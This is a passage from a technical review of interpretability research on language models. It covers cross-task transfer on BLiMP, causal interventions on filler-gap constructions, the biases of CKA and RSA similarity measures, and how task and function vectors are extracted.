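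For *anything*, fine-tuning on one polarity paradigm modestly improves performance on the others, and the improvement is no greater in the largest model than in the smallest. The paradigms cover negation, questions and *only*, but not conditionals, so the table doesn't show whether the model connects *anything* after *not* with *anything* after *if*.

Weber and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. The fine-tuning pairs and the test pairs come from the same templates, so the model may have learned some quirk of the sentences rather than the task. Testing on sentences from a different source would settle this. They also point out that the method needs minimal pairs, which are common in linguistics but rare elsewhere. It is hard to say what a minimal pair would be for summarising an article, for example.

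### Filler-gap sentences in frozen models

Fine-tuning shows how training a model on one task affects another, not how the model computed either task beforehand. The filler-gap results illustrate this difference well because other researchers have studied filler-gap sentences without changing any parameters.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied seven filler-gap constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. These include embedded questions ("I know who the man liked"), clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and topicalisation ("Actually, the boy, the man liked"). Each has a partner without a gap, such as "I know that the man liked", which still needs an object such as *him*.

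Their method, distributed alignment search, looks for a single direction in the activations that carries the information about the gap. Let **s** be the activation at some layer and position for the sentence with the gap, **b** the activation at the same place for the sentence without one, and **a** a direction of length 1. The intervention changes **b** to

**b**′ = **b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**) **a**

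This replaces the part of **b** that lies along **a** with the corresponding part of **s** and leaves the rest unchanged. Boguraev and colleagues train only **a**, so that after the swap the model continues the sentence as if it had a gap, with a full stop instead of *him*. They then apply the same direction to a construction they left out of training.

The direction carried over to the held-out constructions. In single-clause sentences, its effect on them was significantly larger than its effect on either of two controls at every position tested. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used ordinary transitive and intransitive verbs, which require the same choice between a full stop and *him* but involve no displaced word, so a direction that only affected punctuation should have worked there too.

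Boguraev and colleagues' training data also rules out the shortcut that may explain the BLiMP results. It includes every pair both ways round, to insert a gap and to remove one, so a direction that always favoured the full stop would be wrong half the time. Weber and colleagues' fine-tuning on a single paradigm isn't balanced in this way, since the same kind of word is always right.

The sharing was weaker when one sentence was about a person (*who*) and the other about a thing (*what*), even within one construction. A direction from single-clause sentences also worked poorly in the middle of two-clause ones. The sharing was also asymmetric, with some constructions being good sources, whose directions worked widely, and others good sinks, where directions from other constructions worked. Rarer constructions tended to be better sinks, which would make sense if the model handles them with mechanisms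 it developed for common ones. But this pattern rests on only seven constructions, and two don't fit it. Relative clauses are the most common but a poor source, and topicalisation is rare but a poor sink.

Distributed alignment search can also depend on the templates used to train it. Kumon and Yanaka trained it on 200 examples per construction, and it failed to generalise to sentences with entirely new words and a second template. Some of Boguraev and colleagues' findings may therefore be specific to the sentences they used. Activation patching, which needs no training, gave consistent results on both sets of sentences and identified the few attention heads common to all seven constructions.

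Kumon and Yanaka then tested those heads on BLiMP itself. In the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, they multiplied the output of three heads by up to 1.5 and remeasured accuracy, using only pairs of equal length. Accuracy on the filler-gap paradigms rose or stayed the same, and where there was room for improvement it mostly rose steadily with the multiplier. Boosting the same three heads therefore helped across a phenomenon in which Weber and colleagues had found strong interference. The difference between the models may explain some of the contrast, but the result still makes it hard to read negative transfer as a sign that a model lacks a common mechanism. An update can damage a task by changing which word the model gives the higher probability, while leaving the mechanism that both tasks use intact.

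The boosted heads also improved subject-verb agreement, but only when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads track structure over a distance more generally. BLiMP puts agreement and filler-gap sentences under different phenomena, so a similarity between them would not fit the artificial table of ones and zeros. Such similarities could explain some of the variation that the categories do not.

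### The same table for larger models

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the same 67 paradigms without fine-tuning, using seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each paradigm, they found the 1% of units (single numbers in the residual stream) whose size differed most reliably between good and bad sentences. They then counted how many of these units each of the 2,211 pairs of paradigms had in common.

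Agreement again stands out, this time for how many units its paradigms share. On average, paradigms share 69% of their units within determiner-noun agreement, 40% within subject-verb agreement, and 23% within anaphor agreement (*himself* or *herself*). Paradigms from different kinds of agreement share 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement paradigms and all others. This suggests a broader grouping than BLiMP's, which lists the three kinds separately.

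Quantifiers had the second-highest transfer in the table above, yet in the larger models their paradigms share very few units. Larger models may handle quantifiers differently, but the mismatch could also arise because the two methods measure different things. Weber and colleagues had already found that overlap predicts transfer poorly.

The units seem to matter, at least in some models. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues set a paradigm's units to zero, accuracy on new pairs from that paradigm fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop was 21 points in Gemma and less than one in DeepSeek. These tests concern each paradigm's own units, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that causal tests are still needed to establish how important the *shared* agreement units are.

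*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) found much broader sharing in a study of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each of 40 BLiMP paradigms, Li and Kim subtracted the average activation for bad sentences from the average for good ones. They then tested whether the resulting direction separated good sentences from bad ones in the other paradigms. At the end of the sentence, the direction beat a version with shuffled labels in 94% of paradigm pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, but in only 8% in the smallest Pythia model. Excluding pairs from the same phenomenon made little difference to these rates.

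Accuracy was still higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by an average of 6.6% at the end of the sentence. This gap was widest in small and medium-sized models, so a map of a small model may exaggerate the boundaries between phenomena. Sentences of similar length and vocabulary also had higher accuracy, though adjusting for this did not remove the sharing. However, the direction that Li and Kim found could be a general signal that something is wrong with a sentence. A model might produce that signal for both binding and agreement errors, even if it detects them in quite different ways.

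Small models also have gaps that come from their training data. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a GPT-2 Small that scored below chance on nine BLiMP paradigms after training on 100 million tokens of web text. When 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic sentences aimed at a paradigm, scores improved substantially on eight of the nine, including one binding paradigm. Weber and colleagues trained their models for 20 epochs on a corpus of about the same size. The lack of transfer in binding may be due more to how rarely the relevant sentences appear in Wikipedia than to how transformers treat binding.

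### How the map changes during training

Across nine checkpoints, Weber and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities is visible within the first few passes through the corpus and already correlates very highly with the final one. After that it mostly gets stronger, as gradients for paradigms from the same phenomenon become better aligned while those for unrelated paradigms do not. They contrast this with human learning, in which new patterns appear in stages, and suggest that it may explain why carefully ordering training data has helped language models so little.

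Weber and colleagues also report that tasks start out localised and become more distributed, based on the growing number of parameters above the 0.001 threshold. But since the threshold is fixed, more parameters would also pass it if the differentials simply got larger during training, even if the tasks were no more distributed. The fine-tuning method also works better on models with more pretraining, as they note, so some of the strengthening could come from the method rather than the tasks.

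In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) describe a much less even process. They studied BERT models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides, on nine tasks ranging from part-of-speech tagging to question answering. For each task and training checkpoint, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. They treated the directions the probe used as the task's subspace and measured the angles between subspaces.

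Most of the learning happened between steps 1,000 and 10,000 out of 2 million. During this phase, each subspace rotated by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, this rotation had fallen to between 5° and 20°. Related tasks had the most in common between roughly steps 10,000 and 100,000, and less later as the model specialised, whereas Weber and colleagues saw sharing increase until the end of training.

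The two accounts may cover different stretches of training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues equate 10,000 steps with 133 million tokens, so the specialisation sets in after about 1.3 billion tokens. Weber and colleagues' models were trained on roughly 100 million words 20 times, or about 2 billion words in all. The first few passes would come at the end of the critical phase or just after it, and training would stop before most of the specialisation. This alignment is rough because the architectures and measures differ, but it would make both observations correct.

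Kumon and Yanaka's results from Pythia checkpoints suggest the same. The filler-gap mechanism for embedded questions nearly reached its final strength by step 4,000, while the mechanism for the much rarer pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was…") was still developing at step 10,000. Each Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens, so even the mechanism for the more common construction took about 8 billion tokens to develop. Weber and colleagues' models may have stopped learning long before they could have developed a comparable mechanism.

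The map of tasks might also stabilise early simply because it partly reflects the datasets. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found traces of the final pattern at step 0, when the models' parameters were still random. At that point, similarities between tasks can only come from the data and the architecture, for instance because two datasets contain the same words. Building the same table from an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the pattern was there from the start.

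## Comparing the activations that tasks produce

Researchers can use activations to compare an untrained model with a trained one, or models trained on different tasks, without minimal pairs. They run both models on the same inputs, record the vectors at some layer and measure how similar they are. The 17th number in one model's residual stream has no particular connection with the 17th in another's, and two models may spread the same information over different combinations of numbers, so comparing the vectors number by number would be pointless.

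### Comparing tables instead of vectors

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the neuroscientists' method, avoids the problem by comparing distances between inputs. Suppose two models each read "John did not see", "If John sees" and "The capital of France is". In the first model, the activations for the two prompts about John are a distance of 1 apart, and they are 5 and 6 away from the activation for the prompt about France. In the second model, the corresponding distances are 2, 10 and 12. Both models therefore arrange the three prompts in the same way, whatever the individual numbers are. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for input i, then

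RSA = correlation of ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖ with ‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖, over all pairs of inputs

and the result here is 1.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues described in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), works in a similar way. Let X be a table with one row per input and one column for each number in the first model's activations, and let Y be the same for the second model. After subtracting each column's average, the formula, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives it, is

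CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. XᵀY records how far each number in one model rises and falls with each number in the other. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes an equivalent way to read it. XXᵀ and YYᵀ are tables of the similarity between every pair of inputs in each model, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as one long vector.

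Rotating all of a model's activations, multiplying them all by the same number or adding the same vector to each changes neither score. These operations leave the arrangement of the inputs intact, so the scores should stay the same. But stretching the activations along only one direction changes both scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points this out for CKA, and this sensitivity causes most of the problems discussed later in this section.

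Both methods also need the same inputs on each side. Row 5 of X and row 5 of Y have to come from the same prompt, or there would be no reason to compare the two tables entry by entry. This is awkward for a task space, because translation and addition normally have different prompts. One solution is to give a model the same texts under two instructions, such as translating a review and judging whether it is positive. However, the two tables will then have a good deal in common simply because they are about the same reviews. Another is to train a separate model on each task and run them all on common inputs. (Within a single model the numbers do match up, so researchers can also average the activations for each task and compare the averages directly.)

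CKA can be high even when two sets of activations are unrelated. When there are few inputs and many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so any two tables of their similarities look much the same. For random activations with d dimensions and n inputs, the expected CKA is about d/(d + n), which is 0.80 for 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions, and an unbiased version of CKA corrects for it.

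Probes, like the classifiers that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained on BERT's activations, address the narrower question of whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. High accuracy on new sentences suggests that they do, but the probe may have learned the task itself instead of using information the model had already computed. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so any success is due to the probe's capacity to memorise. The probe is informative only to the extent that it does better on the real task than on the control.

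An untrained network is another useful control. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, could read one simple feature from a network with random weights at 98% accuracy or better. The feature was the value of one input, which the random weights had passed along with everything else. Even a probe that passes both controls shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

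### A generalist and its specialists

Probe scores are also hard to compare across tasks, since an accuracy on sentiment and a quality score for translation are not on the same scale. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, used CKA instead. They wanted to know where in a model the information specific to each task appears after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. Their procedure was as follows:

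1. They took Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023 with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each residual-stream vector.
2. They fine-tuned one copy on more than 60 datasets together, including translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. This was the generalist.
3. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each dataset alone. These were the control models, or specialists.
4. For each dataset, they ran the generalist and the matching specialist on the same instructions, recorded the activation at the last token in every layer, and calculated the CKA between the two.
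5. They repeated the comparison with the original Llama 2 in place of the generalist.

The control models help show whether the changes from instruction tuning are related to a given task. Comparing Llama 2 before and after tuning would only show which layers had changed. If the generalist has a high CKA with the translation specialist, it arranges its representations of translation prompts much like a model fine-tuned only to translate.

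The original Llama 2 was very similar to the specialists in its early layers and less similar in its later ones, so training on a single task mostly changes the later layers. Similarity in those layers stayed high for sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and commonsense reasoning, but was low for translation, summarisation and coreference resolution (working out what a word like *she* refers to). Zhao and colleagues take the high similarity to mean that the original model already encoded the first three tasks well.

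For the generalist, they divide the layers into three groups:

| Layers | Name | Similarity to the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Shared | For many tasks, lower than the original Llama 2's |
| 10–15 | Transition | High for all tasks |
| 16–32 | Refinement | Still high, though somewhat less so |

The evidence for the transition is fairly good. Between layers 10 and 15, two-dimensional plots of the activations also show the tasks separating more clearly than in the original model, and the generalist starts to need more dimensions to account for 99% of the variation. The plots are weaker evidence than the CKA scores, because prompts for different tasks also differ in wording, which could cause the separation. Small datasets don't seem to have inflated the scores, since Zhao and colleagues found no clear correlation between a dataset's size and its CKA.

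The "shared" label is more doubtful. Each score compares two models on one task, and none compares two tasks. The scores show that the generalist's early layers moved away from those of the specialists. Zhao and colleagues infer that these layers became more general, as happens in other multi-task models. But the generalist trained for up to 100,000 steps and each specialist for up to 10,000, so the generalist's early layers may have moved further simply because it trained longer. The experiment with one set of texts and several instructions would test sharing more directly.

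The three groups also don't carry over to new tasks. The generalist overtook the original Llama 2 in the middle and upper layers on seven tasks it had never trained on, including maths problems and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. But the scores varied so much between tasks that Zhao and colleagues could not identify a transition zone. They also note that they studied one model at one size, and trained it with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

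A University of Edinburgh thesis, *Unified framework for decomposing neural representations and analyzing specialization in language models*, includes this study, with the same three groups, and related work on text domains and 33 languages. It concludes that generalist models divide their activations into specialised subspaces for different kinds of data. The CKA scores alone don't establish this, because a generalist could resemble every specialist without keeping the tasks in separate subspaces.

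All of these models started from the same Llama 2, which makes high similarity much easier to get. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained 30 small transformers from different random starting points on sentences from one artificial grammar, and compared every pair. The average CKA was only about 0.25 in the attention layers and 0.5 in the MLP layers, although every network had learned the same language. Spending some of the training on one part of the grammar first raised CKA in the attention layers for full sentences by 8% to 22%. A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that two networks do different things, at least when they started from different weights.

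### When an easy feature hides a hard one

A high CKA can be just as misleading. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Representation biases* with an experiment from their 2024 paper. They trained a small network to read 32 bits and give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one particular bit. The hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even, as in the subtasks of multitask sparse parity. The trained network got both answers right on every new input.

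They then looked at the last hidden layer, from which the network computes both answers in a single linear step. For each feature, they measured how much of the variance in the activations the feature's value alone explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%.

The RSA scores were correspondingly lopsided. This network appeared very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Someone who saw only these scores would probably conclude that it hadn't learned the hard feature at all.

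A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Let e and h be an easy and a hard feature, each of them +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the other. A network that computes both has two numbers in its activation, √10 × e and h, so the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one. Dividing every product by the number of inputs (which cancels out), XᵀX has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

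‖XᵀX‖ = √(10² + 1²) = 10.05

For a second network whose activation is just e, YᵀY is 1 and XᵀY has the entries √10 and 0. For a third whose activation is just h, YᵀY is again 1 but XᵀY has the entries 0 and 1. This gives

CKA with the easy-only network = 10 / 10.05 = 0.995

CKA with the hard-only network = 1 / 10.05 = 0.10

The first network does twice as much as the second, yet CKA puts them almost at the maximum. If the two features had equal variance, both scores would be 0.71. CKA exaggerates the difference because it squares the variances in the denominator, so that a ratio of 10 to 1 becomes 100 to 1. RSA is a little milder, and over many inputs gives 0.97 and 0.20. (In the real network, more than 40% of the variance belonged to neither feature, which would affect these scores too.)

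Other common analyses have the same weakness. Principal component analysis, for example, summarises activations by the directions along which they vary most. In one of the networks from the 2024 paper, two components were enough to recover the easy answer perfectly, but recovery of the hard answer stayed at chance until Lampinen and colleagues kept at least four. A plot of the top two components would show two neat clusters but miss the hard answer, which is half of what the network computes.

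The 2024 experiments found similar imbalances in transformers. In models that answered several questions about a string of letters, features explained more of the variance just before the output if they were simpler or came earlier in the sequence of answers. In models that answered questions about English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance than those with only two, such as whether the subject was singular.

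How common a feature is also affects how much variance it explains. In the small networks, a feature present in 10% of the training inputs explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. This is partly because a feature that is nearly always absent doesn't vary much. It is still a concern for maps of language, because some tasks, such as polarity items in simple questions, are so rare that a comparison over ordinary sentences would reveal very little about them.

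The imbalance doesn't always favour the simpler feature. In one type of image network, an object's shape accounted for more of the variance in activations than its colour did, although colour was easier and the network learned it first. In some of the small networks, a particular combination of training settings slightly reversed the usual pattern. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every model.

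### Why hard features take up less variance

Lampinen and colleagues identify two causes, one of which is the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first. The variance of the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, particularly while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed but didn't close.

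The other is that a nonlinear feature can have several encodings that are not equivalent to each other. Exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, is the simplest example. A network can compute it from "either bit is 1" and "both bits are 1", subtracting the second from the first. It can also compute it from "only the first bit is 1" and "only the second bit is 1", adding the two together:

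| Input bits | Either | Both | Only first | Only second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks always give the right answer, but the first has identical activations for 0 1 and 1 0, and the second has identical activations for 0 0 and 1 1. Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. Over these four inputs, their CKA is 0.20 and their RSA is −0.79. An easy feature is just the value of one bit, and it doesn't allow this choice between solutions.

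To test whether this explained the gap, Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance related to the four bits that determine the hard feature, including any encoding built from them, instead of only the variance related to the final answer. This change alone left a large gap, but the gap disappeared when the network had also learned the hard feature first. The two causes together therefore seem to account for most of the effect in these small networks.

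Different encodings also make hard tasks look less alike than they are. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to each other. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on several features at once, those trained only on hard features looked less like others trained on the same features than like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. This could explain some of the low CKA between Schulz and colleagues' transformers, since a grammar has many nonlinear features for a network to encode.

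### One function, many sets of activations

These experiments show that training can produce misleading similarities, but not how far a network's activations are free to vary while its behaviour stays the same. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked this out exactly for two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse completely. Such a network computes

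ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, ŷ is the output and W₁x is the hidden activation. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels in the middle. But the hidden activation becomes QW₁x. If Q is a rotation, RSA and CKA don't notice. If Q stretches one direction more than another, both scores change even though the network does exactly what it did before.

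In the made-up case above, one network has ten times as much variance for e as for h. We can stretch its activation until h has ten times as much variance as e, and adjust the output weights so that its outputs stay the same. The CKA between the original and stretched versions is only 20/101, or about 0.20, whereas the easy-only network scored 0.995 against the original.

Braun and colleagues show that the freedom goes much further. They chose weights for which the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, while the network still solves its task perfectly. They also reshaped the activations of a nonlinear handwritten-digit classifier for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer to any training example. Two networks can also have identical hidden activations but compute different functions, because the weights after those activations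 can differ.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an even more extreme example, to show that a system can compute with information it never holds in readable form. In a toy version, someone adds a secret number, say 57, to each of two numbers and gives the results to another person, who can add them without knowing the originals. The owner of the secret then subtracts 114 to get the true sum. Real schemes allow any algebraic calculation on encrypted data and hide the values far better. Each intermediate result decrypts to the right value for that step, but comparing the encrypted values without the key would reveal essentially nothing.

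The example of homomorphic encryption proves only that correct, systematic computation doesn't require activations that a person can interpret. Nobody claims that language models encrypt their activations. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for most purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical constraints like this may push networks towards simpler formats.

Braun and colleagues identify one such constraint. Among all the linear networks that solve a task, those with the smallest total weights have a table of similarities that depends only on the training data. The same is true of those that minimise the hidden activations and output weights together. RSA is reliable when both networks are of the same kind, but it gives an imperfect score across the two kinds even when the networks compute the same function. Resistance to noise in the weights favours such networks, because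 the expected error from that noise grows with the size of the hidden activations and output weights. Accuracy on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs don't favour them. Training methods that keep weights small could have a similar effect to weight noise, which might explain why separately trained networks often have similar activations.

Yamins and Nayebi make a stronger case for similarity in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). They prove that if two networks have no redundant units and their final layers are the same up to a linear transformation, then with rare exceptions their earlier layers also match, unit by unit apart from rescaling. Harder tasks require a network to use more units and can be solved in fewer ways. XOR on four inputs is presumably too easy for this to apply, since two hidden units can solve it in the two different ways above.

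The two sets of results are more compatible than they look. Linear networks allow any Q, but in a nonlinear network most choices of Q would change the output. The changes that preserve the output are mainly rescaling units, duplicating them or adding useless ones, and RSA and CKA are sensitive to all three. Yamins and Nayebi agree that such differences can completely dominate the raw scores. They show that one can in principle remove these differences, leaving a core geometry that two minimal solutions to a hard task would share.

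These results apply to a language model only if it is close to minimal, a question Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work. Their unit-by-unit result covers a transformer's attention heads and MLP blocks, but the residual stream matches only up to a linear transformation. Most activation comparisons, including the one in *Layer by Layer*, use the residual stream or something close to it. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that networks might look similar in practice merely because they have all learned the same easy features.

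### Checks that catch the problem

Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that comparing activations is useless. The two-feature network and the easy-only network get a high similarity score because both compute the easy feature, which affects their answers. But it is a mistake to treat that score as a complete account of what the two networks do.

Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that unequal variance might not be a bias, since it reflects real differences between the features and has real effects. In the 2024 paper, they trained new classifiers on a network's activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A feature with more variance is therefore easier for later training to pick up, and a map that gives it more weight might predict transfer better than one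 that treats all features equally. They are sympathetic to this objection, but reply that the inferences people draw from RSA are biased whether or not the activations are. That seems right, and it means that a similarity score could be a fair guide to what a model will learn next even if it is a poor measure of what the model can do now.

The simplest check is to test the behaviour directly. A network that gets the hard answer right every time has learned it, whatever its CKA with a hard-only network. A language model can likewise be tested on each task before the similarities are interpreted, which takes little work when the tasks are known in advance.

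It also helps to compare several networks trained on the same task from different starting points, because their similarity sets a realistic ceiling. If two hard-only networks score only 0.2 with each other, a score of 0.1 between one of them and a generalist isn't evidence that the generalist lacks the feature. *Layer by Layer* doesn't provide this ceiling, because it compares each task with a single specialist that shares the generalist's starting point.

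When researchers know which feature is likely to dominate, they can hold it constant. In the made-up case, if every input has e = +1, only h varies. The CKA with the hard-only network then rises from 0.10 to 1, while the CKA with the easy-only network is undefined because its activations no longer vary. Minimal pairs work on the same principle. In a comparison of tasks, researchers would hold constant features like topic, length and prompt template, which are easy to compute and probably account for much of the variance.

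Changing the metric is less effective. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results when they used angles instead of distances in RSA. Rescaling every direction to the same variance would stop the easy feature from dominating, but it would also magnify noise. In their network, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the two answers, but after rescaling, all the others would count just as much.

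Interventions are the strongest check, because they test what activations do instead of how much they vary. In the 2024 paper, Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference between activations with and without a feature, and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the network ran. Using the difference for the easy feature, they could reverse the easy answer on every input without affecting any of the hard answers. The same method worked for the hard feature unless the change was extremely large, so the feature with 5% of the variance controlled its own answer just as effectively. The hard feature also needed a smaller change. In the made-up case, the two values of h are 2 apart and those of e are 6.3 apart, so reversing h takes a change about a third as large. A large change in activations after fine-tuning is therefore not necessarily the most important one. Researchers who patch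 whole task vectors into a model rely on the same kind of causal test.

An intervention can only test a direction that somebody has already found, and researchers often find candidates with regression, clustering or principal components, which favour features with high variance. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the others, so that feature looks like the only cause of a behaviour when it is one of several. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend characterising the behaviour as completely as possible first. If the known features don't account for some of a model's correct answers, the activations must contain something else to look for.

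## Extracting a vector that stands for a task

Researchers need a direction to test in an intervention, and they can get one fairly directly from prompts with worked examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model will usually continue with *Yellow*. Its activations must contain whatever it has learned about the task from the examples. If a single vector holds that information, inserting the vector into the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make it answer with colours there too.

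The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write a set of prompts, each with several worked examples of the task followed by a new query.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations at the last token (the final arrow), taking either the whole residual stream at some layer or the outputs of selected attention heads.
3. Average the activations over the prompts.
4. Run the model on a query with no examples and insert the average at the last token.
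5. Compare the accuracy with what the model manages without the vector, and with what it manages when it has the examples.

Researchers often extract a vector from each layer and keep the one that works best. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), for instance, used 100 prompts with 60 examples each, then tried the vector from each layer on 100 queries.

The result is a task vector. The term originally referred to something else, the weight-space task vector, which is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original model's. With one vector for each task, the angles between vectors can be used to fill in a table comparing each pair of tasks.

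### Two recipes from 2023

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the whole residual stream at the final arrow. By then the model has also processed the query, so the vector might contain information about corn as well as the task. They therefore extracted the vector from a prompt that ended with a dummy query, such as *Plum*. To answer *Corn*, they ran the model again and replaced the entire activation at the arrow with this vector.

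They tested seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as naming a country's capital or turning *go* into *going*. With the vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Their accuracy was only 10% to 20% when they had neither the vector nor examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the information. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated anything, and then gave one head the average output it has on correct prompts:

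effect of a head = p(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − p(right answer, without)

They averaged this over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest effects, which for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, meant 10 out of 448. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream about a third of the way up the model, and on six tasks the average accuracies were:

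| | GPT-J, no examples | GPT-J, shuffled examples | Llama 2 70B, no examples | Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 5.5% | 39.1% | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Average residual stream | 9.5% | 79.5% | – | – |
| Function vector | 57.5% | 90.8% | 83.8% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so 100% would mean the vector works as well as the examples.

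The average residual stream adds only four points when GPT-J is given no examples, although Hendel and colleagues got good results from the residual stream of the same model. The tasks and layers differed, but the method of insertion probably matters too. Replacing an activation removes whatever the model had computed at that position, whereas adding to it does not.

Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given prompts of the form 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. However, Todd and colleagues use the same ten attention heads for every task, so a map made from these vectors can only reflect similarities and differences between tasks that pass through those heads.

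### What a successful insertion shows

If a model starts giving antonyms once the vector is inserted, the vector is sufficient to trigger the task in that setting. This doesn't explain how the model finds each antonym. The same vector turns *hot* into *cold* and *big* into *small*, and it is unlikely to contain every pair, so the later layers must find the particular word. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors largely stop working when inserted in late layers, as one would expect if the model needed those layers to find the word. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

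Even if inserting the vector makes the model perform the task, the model may not normally rely on it. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving LLaMA examples of one task and inserting the vector for another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for *-ing* forms such as *going*, the model followed the vector 95% of the time, even though its later layers still had access to the examples. It did so 77% and 78% of the time for two other pairs of tasks. This is decent evidence that the later layers depend mainly on the residual stream at the arrow, but the vector replaces that entire stream, so the test doesn't isolate the part that matters.

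In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether part of an activation is enough to restore a task. They started from prompts whose examples no longer shared one relation, and patched in part of the activation from a clean prompt. In Llama 3 8B, patching a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching the remaining 4,000 or so dimensions restored none. Random subspaces of the same size restored very little. This goes further than showing that the vector is sufficient, because it also shows that the part outside the subspace is not. However, Tang and colleagues warn that patching a subspace can steer a model without identifying the subspace that the original computation used. They also needed about 70 directions for a family of relations, which is a small number but well above one.

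Researchers have also tried to read task vectors by converting them into scores for words, as the model does with the output of its last layer. For the vector that translates French into English, the ten highest-scoring words include *English*, *Mason* and *gram*. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode the kind of word the task produces, but that this information alone isn't enough to recreate the vector's effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) argues that function vectors can steer a model without being readable in this way.

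### A stricter definition

Both recipes define a task vector by what works. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define it by what produced the text instead. They assume that each sequence comes from one of K hidden tasks, and the model has to work out which from the tokens so far. If hₜ is the residual stream at some layer after t tokens, the vector for task k is

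θₖ = the limit, as t grows, of (average hₜ on task k − average hₜ over all tasks)

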